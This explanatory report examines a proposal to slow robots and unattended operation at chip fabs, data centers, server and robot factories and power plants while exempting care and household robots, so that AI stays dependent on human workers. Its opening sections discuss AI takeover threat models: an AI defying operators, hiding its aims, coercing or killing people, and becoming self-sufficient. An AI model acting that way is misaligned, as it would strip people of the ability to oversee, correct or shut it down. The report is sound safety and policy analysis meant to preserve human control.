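# Can robotics restraint target AI supply chains while exempting care and household robots?

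## Why slow robots in AI's supply chain but not in homes?

AI models run on specialized chips in data centers, and people still do much of the work of building and repairing the equipment these models depend on. Technicians replace failed servers, crews look after power plants and transmission lines, and engineers in chip factories, known as fabs, maintain the machines that make new chips. Robots already do part of this work, and companies want them to do more.

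Some people who worry about losing control of advanced AI regard this human labor as a safeguard and would like to keep it for a while. A *targeted restraint* is a policy that would try to do this while limiting the drawbacks. It would slow robots and unattended operation in the *AI supply chain*, which consists of the chip fabs, data centers, power plants and robot factories that AI needs to run and grow, along with their suppliers. It would leave other work unrestricted, above all care, farm and household work, the *exempt uses*. For example, a fab would face a limit on robots that a nursing home could buy freely.

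### Why dependence might protect people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that such an AI would probably have doomed itself, because people operate the power grid that data centers need and make replacements for the parts that break. The chips also wear out, after about five to seven years by the group's estimate, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each stage. Engineers learn much of the necessary knowledge through apprenticeship and long experience, not from manuals. An AI that killed these people would therefore lose repairs and power first, and later its supply of chips.

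AI's dependence on human workers also gives people some leverage in situations well short of catastrophe. If an AI system began to defy its operators, the workers who maintain it could refuse to continue. They would have to notice the problem and act together, but the AI would have no other workforce to replace them.

Robots weaken this check by supplying another workforce, but they don't remove it at once. AI Impacts points out that robot hands as good as human ones would not bring the necessary skills, since most people have good hands and still could not run a fab. A cautious AI would want to practice first, and people would spot an AI practicing chipmaking much more easily than one hiding its motives. But if companies automate fabs and power plants for ordinary commercial reasons, the AI would get that practice openly, and nobody would have cause to treat it as a warning.

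Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, has long doubted that machines could maintain themselves without people. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* reports his argument that robots able to repair every other machine would be fantastically complex and would need still more robots to service them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes a project that asked how an AI could cause human extinction. He lists four things the AI would need: the objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the capacity to carry on without people. The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. Slowing robots in AI's supply chain targets the capacity to carry on without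 people.

An AI's dependence on human workers gives less protection than the argument first suggests. An AI might take over without killing anyone and keep people at work, by persuasion or by force. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could enslave people, or destroy them and itself together, without any robots, but that it would need machinery that runs without people to rule a world without them. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals that make its own survival matter. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial workarounds. Dependence is best understood as an obstacle to an AI killing everyone and surviving, and as a source of delay and warning before some other very bad outcomes.

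### Self-sufficient AI

The safeguard disappears once AI becomes self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed the term *self-sufficient AI* in January 2026. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry and robots that support them, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. To qualify, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their own hardware, not just stay switched on. They would also have to expand it, which could mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and putting up the buildings and power sources to run them.

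Cotra's definition depends on what robots are doing as well as on what AI is capable of. An AI might be able to run the whole supply chain while people still build and maintain the power plants. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy enough robots in time to save the grid, though Cotra allows that it could find a creative solution. A targeted restraint would try to preserve this gap between what AI could do and what people have let it do. Cotra expects the gap to close quickly if nobody intervenes, because AI companies, fabs and their equipment makers will race to automate.

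Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and the safeguard could weaken well before it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes an earlier milestone called adequacy, when machines in an industry can first produce anything at all without people, however badly. No major industry has ever reached it. If all the people left farming, the tractors would sit in the field. Adequacy in AI production would mean that the fabs, power plants and the rest of the supply chain could keep running by themselves, even if poorly. Cotra thinks that once AI is far better than people at AI research, reaching that point would mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

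A simpler measure is the number of people that AI still needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discuss what happens as that number falls. Cotra guesses that it is now in the tens of millions. Once it drops to thousands or hundreds, an AI would need to coerce or recruit only a small group. These workers might not need much training, since an AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether. But he thinks it would take far more than a few thousand workers, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world and need people on site, such as at a mine in Chile. The two disagree much more sharply about dates. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's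 median estimate is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee also discuss a route that no robot rule would cover. A very capable AI might develop small self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and bypass the conventional industrial base. Cotra does not think anyone can call this very unlikely. Lee suspects that it would need a different technological paradigm and decades of work. If Cotra is right, a targeted restraint would block only one of the two routes.

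### Why leave care, farms and households out

The case for the exemption is mostly about aging and scarce labor. In many countries the population is getting older and the number of people of working age is shrinking, and care homes and farms have trouble finding staff. Robots could lift patients, pick fruit or clean houses where no worker is available, and they could let some people stay at home who would otherwise have to move into care. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the safety research lab Convergent Robotics in 2026 because they fear what advanced robots might do, still count greater independence for elderly and disabled people among the benefits. A ban on all capable robots would take that help away from people who have nothing to do with running AI. Including care robots in the ban would also gain little directly, because they don't keep data centers running.

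### The machines in question

Robots differ in how much their bodies limit them to one job. A fixed arm, such as a welding arm in a car plant, is bolted to the floor and works on whatever comes within reach. A wheeled mobile robot moves things from place to place. Starship's delivery robot, which Lee describes as a box on wheels that goes four miles an hour, delivers lunch along sidewalks. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and can handle stairs and rough ground; Boston Dynamics' Spot inspects industrial plants. Many service robots are *special-purpose robots*, built for one kind of task, like the robot vacuum cleaner.

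A *general-purpose humanoid* is a mobile robot with arms and hands that can take on new tasks through software. The Chinese company Unitree makes several. Humanoids are appealing because homes, hospitals and factories already have doors, tools and shelves that suit a human body, so owners don't have to rebuild these places for the robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to matter most for the many less common jobs in AI's supply chain, where designing a separate machine for each job would make little sense.

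The software is changing as well. Engineers traditionally programmed each motion of an industrial robot. A *robot foundation model* is a large model that controls a robot and is trained on many tasks, often with many robot bodies. It typically takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs movements for the motors. Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) defines these models as systems trained to think and physically act. One example is Physical Intelligence's π0.5. According to Alt and colleagues, it has worked in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, and 97.6% of its training examples came from a mixture that included data from different robots, web images and handwritten labels. They add that such models still often fail on unfamiliar objects and tasks, and still need adapting to a particular body. Even so, what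 a robot learns in one setting can now become part of a model that runs in another, which was hardly possible with the welding arm.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of restraining robots so that AI keeps needing people has no official origin. An early version appears in a reader's comment on an essay by Lee in the newsletter Understanding AI. Responding to the observation that few if any robots could fix power lines or replace failing servers, the reader said this would soon change and suggested banning humanoids and other dexterous robots, partly to make sure "the computers still need us to maintain them." The reader also wanted to protect jobs, and conceded that the economic cost would be huge. The ban would have spared big, clunky machines but covered dexterous robots everywhere, including in care homes.

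Another reader proposed a narrower rule under which repair robots would take orders only from an on-site operator, never over the internet, and each operator would control up to ten machines. The ban's author replied that such a rule has to work worldwide against people with strong reasons to break it, and that an inspector can recognize human-level dexterity more easily than a hidden wireless connection. Lee advised in the thread keeping AI out of control of weapons and other key infrastructure. That comes close to the first half of a targeted restraint, though it concerns who is in control and does not limit robots themselves.

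The second half has a forerunner in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, fears that businesses will automate one industry after another until a complete "machine economy" can run without people. Critch calls for worldwide coordination to give lasting priority to industries that serve humans rather than machines, including healthcare and agriculture. This division of the economy closely resembles the one between AI's supply chain and the exempt uses, but Critch doesn't use it to propose a rule about robots and mainly urges people to build businesses in the industries that serve humans.

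The detailed policy plan closest in spirit is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* says part of the deal would limit how fast the world may deploy new computing power and new robots. This would slow robots for the sake of AI safety, but the plan doesn't seem meant to keep AI dependent on human labor. In the slowed-down world described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

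The closest thing to a targeted restraint from a research institute is in RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). It argues that limits on robots should usually depend on where the robots work, with few restrictions on specialized machines and bans at exceptionally critical sites, as part of a longer list of possible rules. Its reason is that an adversary, or an AI out of control, could hijack robots in large numbers and use them to attack people and infrastructure. It mentions human labor only in passing, noting that the skilled people needed for repairs after such an attack might be scarce because robots had taken over their work. A rule based on the hijacking risk would extend to homes, where a hijacked humanoid is also dangerous, whereas the dependence argument is about robots that can keep AI running.

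In politics, the objection to robots has been about jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), has also attacked plans to build millions of robots. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he includes healthcare among the sectors where he says robots will displace workers. Anyone who objects to robots because of job losses has little reason to exempt care homes. Safety researchers who worry about automated industry have mostly asked for more research. In *Jan Erik Vinje’s Shortform*, Vinje describes a core danger he calls an "Industrial Singularity," in which AI and robots run everything from mining to high-tech manufacturing with no human involved. He calls for more work on the safety of physical AI in response.

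No government plan, bill or research institute proposal appears to combine restraint on robots at the sites AI depends on, a deliberate exemption for care, farms and households, and the stated purpose of keeping AI dependent on people. People have proposed these elements separately, for different reasons.

The first piece looks more manageable, at least at the core of the supply chain. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that only a few firms can make AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds one of the key machines they use. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centers to register with governments and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with the rules for makers of addictive medicines, and argues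 that chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

There is no such short list for robots. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes humanoids as promising for both industrial and healthcare roles, so similar machines would be restricted in some places and exempt in others. A government can list the sites where it wants to slow robots, but a general-purpose robot isn't tied to one site. A humanoid that folds laundry in a care home this year might carry parts in a robot factory next year after a software change.

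## Which jobs at these sites still need people, and which robots are taking them?

Humanoids are still rare at the sites AI depends on. Most of the automation there is fixed machinery that does one task very well, and the robots companies are now adding are mostly arms, carts and four-legged machines for inspection. People mainly do work that comes up irregularly or differs from one machine to the next, such as repairs and cabling.

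### Chip fabs

Chip fabs are among the most automated factories in the world. Chips start as thin disks of silicon called wafers, which go through hundreds of processing steps over weeks or months. The wafers travel in sealed pods that hold up to 25. Software routes the pods, and vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry them between machines. At each machine, a vehicle lowers the pod onto a shelf at the front, and a small robot arm moves the wafers inside one at a time. Chipmakers automated this work partly because people shed particles that ruin chips. The vehicles and arms are special-purpose robots, and large fabs have relied on them for about two decades.

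Maintenance is much harder to automate. The machines that etch and coat wafers leave residue on their chamber walls and wear out the parts inside. A technician has to stop the machine, let air into the vacuum chamber, remove the worn parts, clean the walls, fit new parts and seals, and close the chamber. Test wafers then show whether it is clean enough for production. The procedure depends on the make and model, and sometimes on what the technician finds after opening the machine.

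Samsung, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips use, wants robots to do some of this work. In September, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company had formed an organization to develop and deploy fab robots. Their likely first task is preventive maintenance, the regular servicing that keeps machines from breaking down. In late November, *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report based on industry sources, said Samsung plans to choose outside robot companies as partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. Samsung aims to minimize the manual work left in its fabs, which is mostly maintaining equipment, supplying parts and managing the facilities.

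Neither report specifies what kind of robot Samsung will use. It could be a humanoid, an arm on a wheeled base, or a different machine for each task. For a targeted restraint, the schedule matters more than the type of robot. If the schedule holds, a government that acted in 2027 would be acting before the maintenance robots were installed in Samsung's fabs, and stopping a company from installing machines is usually easier than making it remove them.

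Samsung is also reportedly working with its rivals SK Hynix and Micron on shared charging standards for mobile robots in fabs, to speed up automation and prepare for factories without workers (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). The three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so a standard they adopted would cover nearly all of that link in the AI supply chain. Common specifications would let robots use charging equipment from any manufacturer (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). A fab could then buy robots from several suppliers without installing separate chargers for each. The companies would have little reason to agree on a charging standard if they expected to own only a few robots, though the standard would not make robots better at repairs.

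The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries has used Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, at its Vermont fab for more than four years, according to 최 (2026), in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*. Spot walks among pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment, reading gauges and measuring temperatures so that staff learn of overheating early. In Singapore, two Spots have patrolled the subfab, the floor of supporting equipment beneath the production area, since April 2026. By mid-November they had covered about 900 kilometers, made more than 90,000 inspections (roughly 200 per robot per day) and completed 99% of their missions. The robot also recommends solutions to the problems it reports, according to a photo caption in Subhani (2026), in *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots*.

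Spot takes over the rounds, but a technician still makes the repairs, such as replacing the pump. GlobalFoundries hopes that a humanoid could eventually do some of this hands-on work. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that Spot would go to GlobalFoundries sites in New York, Vermont, Germany and Singapore, and that tests of its humanoid Atlas would begin in early 2027. These will be the first Atlas trials outside the car industry, according to Yonhap's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026). The companies will first have to find tasks that suit a humanoid, work out what performance and safety a fab would require, and learn whether Atlas can move reliably among the pipes and equipment. 최 describes a plan in which Spot does the repetitive patrols and Atlas does the work that needs arms and hands.

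GlobalFoundries gave up making the most advanced chips in 2018, so its fabs don't produce the leading AI processors. But other companies' subfabs have much the same pumps and gas lines, and TSMC or Samsung could buy the same robots.

### Data centers

Software already does much of the work of running a data center. It moves computing jobs away from faulty servers, restarts machines remotely and adjusts the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, stopped the run 419 times in 54 days. Only three needed significant manual intervention, because the software could restart the job on other machines. Technicians still have to deal with the broken hardware. They swap drives and network cables, and "reseat" components, which means pulling a part out and pushing it back in to restore the electrical contact. They also install new racks,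 while electricians and mechanics maintain the power supply and cooling.

Meta is testing robots for several of these jobs. The fullest public account is *Wired*'s, which draws on interviews with current and former Meta workers and is summarized in TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Since June 2025, Meta has tested two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. A single Kinova arm turns servers off and on again. At the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots reseat components. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the Ohio machine as a rolling platform like a scissor lift with a robot arm attached.

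Some simpler machines are past the trial stage. In 2023, Meta showed a self-driving robot for moving heavy server racks. Such robots now work at several sites, along with others that track inventory. Meta also has a small device that presses the power button on a Mac mini, a desktop computer that lacks the remote controls built into most servers.

The most quoted number from these tests, 80%, is one Meta worker's informal guess. According to TechRepublic, the worker told *Wired* that if robots learn to swap cables well, as much as 80% of the work in certain jobs might one day disappear. Some coverage dropped these conditions. TechRadar's headline has robots replacing up to 80% of "human workload," and its article changes that to 80% of human roles. After more than a year of testing at Altoona, the robots are still slower than human technicians and work under supervision.

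The other robots have limits too. The inventory robots can have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor, and their grayscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about the time lost to charging, and they have to move some of the robots between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are built for AI. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told *Wired* that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." So the robots do best on older, simpler equipment and can't yet handle the AI racks, which matter most for a targeted restraint.

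Research suggests that robots may soon be able to do fine assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* describes a video in which one robot arm picks up a graphics card and hands it to another, which lines it up with the slot and pushes it in. The arms also practiced tying and cutting zip ties. The demonstration took place on a bench, with no neighboring servers to damage.

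Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan responded to the reports by citing America's infrastructure boom and saying that "we need more workers, not fewer." Meta has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Its technicians' fears could still be right, because a company can hire more electricians to build data centers while needing fewer technicians at each finished one. TechRepublic expects that reliable robots would let Meta expand without adding technicians at the same rate. Total employment could therefore keep rising for years while each running site needs fewer people. The number needed per site matters more than total employment for judging whether existing data centers could keep running without their staff.

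Operators can also reduce the need for hands-on work without robots. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the coast of Scotland and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. AI servers run much hotter and fail more often, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a data center can run for a long time without technicians. Google uses optical switches that redirect light with tiny mirrors, so it can rearrange parts of its network without anyone moving a cable. A rule that covered only robots would not restrict either method, which is one reason a targeted restraint would also have to address unattended operation.

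### Server factories

In a server factory, machines place the small components on circuit boards far faster than people could. People then fit the boards into metal trays along with cables, connectors and cooling parts. Foxconn (formally Hon Hai), which has more than 40% of the world market for AI servers, is trying two kinds of robot for this manual work.

Humanoid robots have attracted more attention. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Foxconn and Nvidia were in talks to use them at a Houston plant that makes Nvidia's AI servers, targeting the first quarter of 2026. Foxconn confirmed the plan that October. In *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant*, Reuters reporter Wen-Yee Lee quoted a company statement that the factory would be among the first to use humanoids running Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N, a robot foundation model.

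A senior Foxconn robotics engineer said at an Nvidia conference in early 2026 that the company would deploy "fewer than 10" humanoids on one production line in mid-April to help assemble GB300 servers (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). The robots Foxconn showed at the conference had wheels instead of legs and simple grippers instead of hands. They moved parts, drove screws and handled materials. The engineer had no timeline for harder tasks. A sales director at Solomon, an automation company, estimated that humanoids would need about three more years before they were fully functional in real workplaces.

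Foxconn doesn't appear to have published any results from Houston since then. An undated Nvidia article describes wheeled humanoids "operating in its factories" that pick and place parts, work with two arms and drive screws with controlled force, but it gives no number and doesn't mention Houston. Liao (2026) reports in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* that robots received less coverage at Foxconn's annual technology event in November 2026 than the year before. The company looked beyond two-legged humanoids and highlighted industrial and medical robots. This suggests that Foxconn sees humanoids as one option among several, but it isn't evidence that the pilot failed.

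There are much better figures for the other kind of robot, the robot arm. Nvidia and Hon Hai announced in October 2026 that robot arms had improved the success rates of critical assembly steps, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). The arms worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its systems before they go to customers. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) describes one task, in which the arms had to pick up a busbar (a metal strip that distributes electrical power), put it in place and fasten it with screws at 16 points. They succeeded more than 95% of the time and took 160 seconds, compared with targets of 99.5% and 124 seconds.

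The second task was to plug in four cables, two with large connectors and two with small ones, which must be aligned almost exactly. The robots succeeded 90 to 95% of the time and took an average of 40 seconds per cable. The target was 72 seconds for all four, so plugging them in one at a time would take more than twice as long as it should. If the success rate applies to each cable and failures are independent, the robots would connect all four cables without a failure on only about 66 to 81% of trays, and a person would have to step in on the rest. Nvidia doesn't consider the technology ready for wide use yet, partly because of problems coordinating the arms.

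Nvidia says it wants adaptable robots for this job because it redesigns its products often and makes relatively few test trays, so a production line built around one design would be obsolete before it paid for itself. People still do much of the other manual work in this section for the same reason: the tasks change too often to justify a special machine. New software is starting to make these jobs easier to automate. According to a 2026 Nvidia press release, the startup Skild AI is working with Foxconn on high-precision assembly for production lines that make Nvidia's Blackwell chips into servers. Skild is also putting its general-purpose robot software on arms from ABB and Universal Robots, so that manufacturers don't have to program every task separately. These arms have been standard factory equipment for years, and the software makes them more flexible without changing their hardware.

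### Robot factories

Robot factories show how far conventional automation can go. Since the early 2000s, Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run factories near Mount Fuji where robots make and assemble parts for other robots. Some of this production can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. This method suits Fanuc because the company makes large numbers of similar arms. People still maintain the machines, and Fanuc buys materials, chips and other parts from suppliers who employ people.

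Humanoids are harder to build this way for now because their makers are still changing the designs and producing small numbers, and because a humanoid has many more joints and wires than an industrial arm. Workers do much of the wiring, assembly and testing. Several companies want their humanoids to help with this work. The German company Agile Robots, which introduced its humanoid Agile One in November 2025, told Tuddenham and Sahota that it was testing the robots in its own production. In the United States, Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help build more humanoids, and Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced a similar plan for Apptronik's Apollo. 1X, best known for its household humanoid, also sells to industrial customers.

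A company that uses its own robots in production has an unusually good place to train them, because it controls both the robot and the job. Leo Guo, a Foxconn manager, said that after a humanoid arrives at a server factory, the company still has to collect data from its work to improve it. Even a pilot with fewer than ten robots could therefore speed up development of the next generation of robots. A targeted restraint that allowed small trials would let companies keep gathering this data.

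### Power plants

Many power plants already run with few people or none on site. Operators control many hydroelectric dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely. Large gas, coal and nuclear plants have operators in a control room, but automatic systems make most of the constant adjustments to fuel, water and steam.

People do the inspections and heavy repairs. A large gas turbine that runs continuously needs a major inspection of its hottest parts about every three years, when a crew opens it and replaces worn components. An American nuclear reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months for refueling, and its owner typically brings in hundreds of extra workers, sometimes more than a thousand. AI's dependence on power workers therefore varies over time, since a plant might run for months with little physical work and then need a large skilled crew all at once.

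Robots have been common in inspection for years, mostly in places where people cannot easily go. Crawlers with magnetic wheels climb boiler walls and measure the metal's thickness with ultrasound. Small submersibles examine the inside of reactor vessels, and drones photograph turbine blades and transmission lines. National Grid has used Spot to inspect a converter station in Massachusetts, in a hall that people cannot enter while the equipment is live.

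Robots do less of the repair and construction work. China's State Grid uses robot arms on bucket trucks to connect wires to live distribution lines, while a crew drives the truck, sets up the job and supervises from the ground. Repairing lines after a storm knocks down poles is very different work. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a vehicle with an arm that lifts solar panels into place. Other machines drive the steel posts that hold the panels up. Solar farms suit robots well because building them means repeating the same few steps thousands of times on open ground, but no comparable machine exists for overhauling a gas turbine.

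### How much of this work uses humanoids

The table lists the main types of robot at the four kinds of site, with server factories and robot factories shown separately.

| Site | Human work the robots are meant to do | Type of robot | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabs | Inspecting pumps, motors and gas equipment | Quadruped (Spot) | In regular use, expanding to more sites |
| Chip fabs | Hands-on tasks, not yet chosen | Humanoid (Atlas) | Tests start in early 2027 |
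| Chip fabs | Equipment maintenance and other manual work | Not announced (Samsung) | Evaluation in 2027, use from 2028 |
| Data centers | Moving racks, tracking inventory | Mobile robots | In use at several Meta sites |
| Data centers | Swapping network cables | Two-armed robots | Supervised trial since June 2025 |
| Data centers | Restarting servers, reseating components | Single arms, fixed or on a rolling base | Trials |
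| Server factories | Fitting busbars and connectors | Robot arms | Tested, still short of targets |
| Server factories | Moving parts, driving screws | Wheeled humanoids | Small pilot planned for April 2026, no published results |
| Robot factories | Assembling robots | Humanoids (Agile One and others) | Pilots and plans |
| Power plants and grid | Inspecting boilers, reactors and lines | Crawlers, submersibles, drones, quadrupeds | In regular use |
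| Power plants and grid | Connecting live wires, installing solar panels | Arms on vehicles | In use with human crews |

Humanoids appear in three of the table's eleven rows, and the evidence shows no more than a pilot in any of them. None of the robots in regular use are humanoid. The table also leaves out older fixed machinery, such as the wafer carriers in fabs, which does far more work than all the newer robots combined. A rule that restricted only humanoids would therefore miss nearly all the automation at these sites today, and most of what companies are testing.

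A humanoid-only rule might catch more in the future. Atlas and Samsung's robots are both aimed at the hands-on maintenance that has so far been hard to automate. If humanoids turn out to be the best machines for it, the rule would protect some of the jobs that matter most. Cotra's expectation that general-purpose robots will take over the many less common jobs also suggests the rule could catch more.

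Companies could manage fairly easily without humanoids at the sites at the core of the AI supply chain. Legs are most useful on stairs and rough ground, but data halls, cleanrooms and server factories mostly have flat floors. Meta is already trying arms on a rolling base and two-armed robots for jobs that technicians do by hand. Foxconn's humanoids have wheels and grippers, so a definition of "humanoid" that required legs or humanlike hands would exclude them. A definition that included any mobile robot with two arms would cover Foxconn's machines, but Meta could still use a robot with one arm.

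Current robots have barely reduced the number of people AI needs, which Cotra puts in the tens of millions. They are slower or less reliable than people at most of the hands-on work, and no robot can do the hardest repairs. This leaves some time to impose a targeted restraint before companies come to rely on robots. But the restraint would have to cover arms, carts and quadrupeds as well as humanoids, and fabs cannot do without the robots that carry their wafers.

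## Can AI's supply chain be separated from the rest of the economy?

A targeted restraint would affect people who have nothing to do with AI, because most of the sites it covers also serve other customers. The same fab makes AI chips and phone chips, and the same power plant supplies data centers and hospitals. The number of these people varies a lot between the four kinds of site and is changing fast as AI uses a larger share of the world's chips and electricity.

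These sites could stay open under the restraint, but they would have to keep people in jobs that robots might soon do more cheaply, so bystanders would face higher prices and slower growth. That cost is small today because robots can do little of the work, but it would rise as robots improve.

### Data centers

Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects consumption by those built mainly for AI to triple by 2030, and Enlit World gives the 2030 figure as 465 terawatt-hours. That implies they used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly a third of the total. The other two-thirds went to ordinary computing such as cloud storage, video streaming and company databases.

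AI's share of data center electricity is growing. AI servers could use 55% of US data center electricity in 2030, not counting their cooling, according to the main forecast in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Conventional servers would still make up at least 60% of the machines, but each uses far less power than an AI server.

This difference in power makes AI halls fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary ones within the same building. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. An inspector could therefore recognize an AI hall from its electrical supply and cooling equipment, without looking at any software. A rule could restrict robots in that hall and exempt the ordinary hall next door.

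The rule would miss some AI, since Smith and colleagues count a category of AI servers that have no special chips and run smaller models. These servers matter less for the restraint, because the most capable models need the specialized hardware. A bigger weakness is that companies could perfect their repair robots in the ordinary halls. Drives and network cables are much the same in both kinds of hall, so the robots' skills would largely carry over to the AI halls.

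AI's supply chain also serves more than AI companies. Hospitals and weather services rent AI chips, and developers use them to train the models that control care robots. A rule for AI halls would slow all these users a little, whatever they do with the chips.

### Chip fabs

In 2024 and 2025, AI accounted for a small share of the most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the computing. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips, used about 11% of the wafers for these chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest.

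That has changed quickly. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures don't measure quite the same thing as Epoch AI's, which counted four companies' AI chips across several generations of technology. Chiam and colleagues looked at one generation and included the ordinary processors and network chips in AI systems. But the main reason for the rise is that nearly all the big AI chip designers are moving to the 3-nanometer process at about the same time.

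AI's share of TSMC's revenue is lower, at around a third according to Morgan's *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026). People sometimes quote a much higher number because TSMC reports its sales of "high-performance computing" chips, which made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but also include processors for ordinary PCs. Smartphones accounted for another 21% that quarter, and cars and small connected devices for 4% each, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's earnings call.

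The 3-nanometer lines that make AI chips also make Apple's iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's phone chips, Intel's laptop processors and some chips for cars. A fab can't keep a separate maintenance crew for AI wafers, because the same machine may etch a phone wafer in the morning and an AI wafer in the afternoon. To keep working, a rule would have to cover TSMC's 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, because TSMC moves capacity between them and is converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips.

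If the restraint reduced a fab's output, phone and PC makers would probably lose their wafers before AI companies did. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC already gives AI customers clear priority, and Epoch AI notes that AI chip designers could expand their share by outbidding others. The restraint could therefore make phones scarcer while leaving AI chip production almost unchanged. This risk is small for now, because TSMC's output depends mostly on its cleanroom space, and with a gross margin of 66% it could hire more technicians without raising prices much.

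Two other steps in chipmaking serve AI almost exclusively: making high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a single unit. The four designers took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and about 80 to 85% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging. Epoch AI has also estimated, using a different method, a share of more than 90% for both in 2025.

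Packaging is easier to separate than high-bandwidth memory because it happens on its own production lines. High-bandwidth memory is a kind of DRAM, and its wafers are made in the same fabs as those for ordinary DRAM. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that it makes up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured by capacity. It needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, so it would use a little over a fifth of the wafers. A rule on these fabs would therefore mostly affect memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, while a rule on the later stacking step would mostly affect AI.

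### Power plants

Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect them to use 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. If AI servers use 55% of the electricity that goes to data centers in 2030, they will account for about 6.5% of the US total, leaving more than 90% for other uses.

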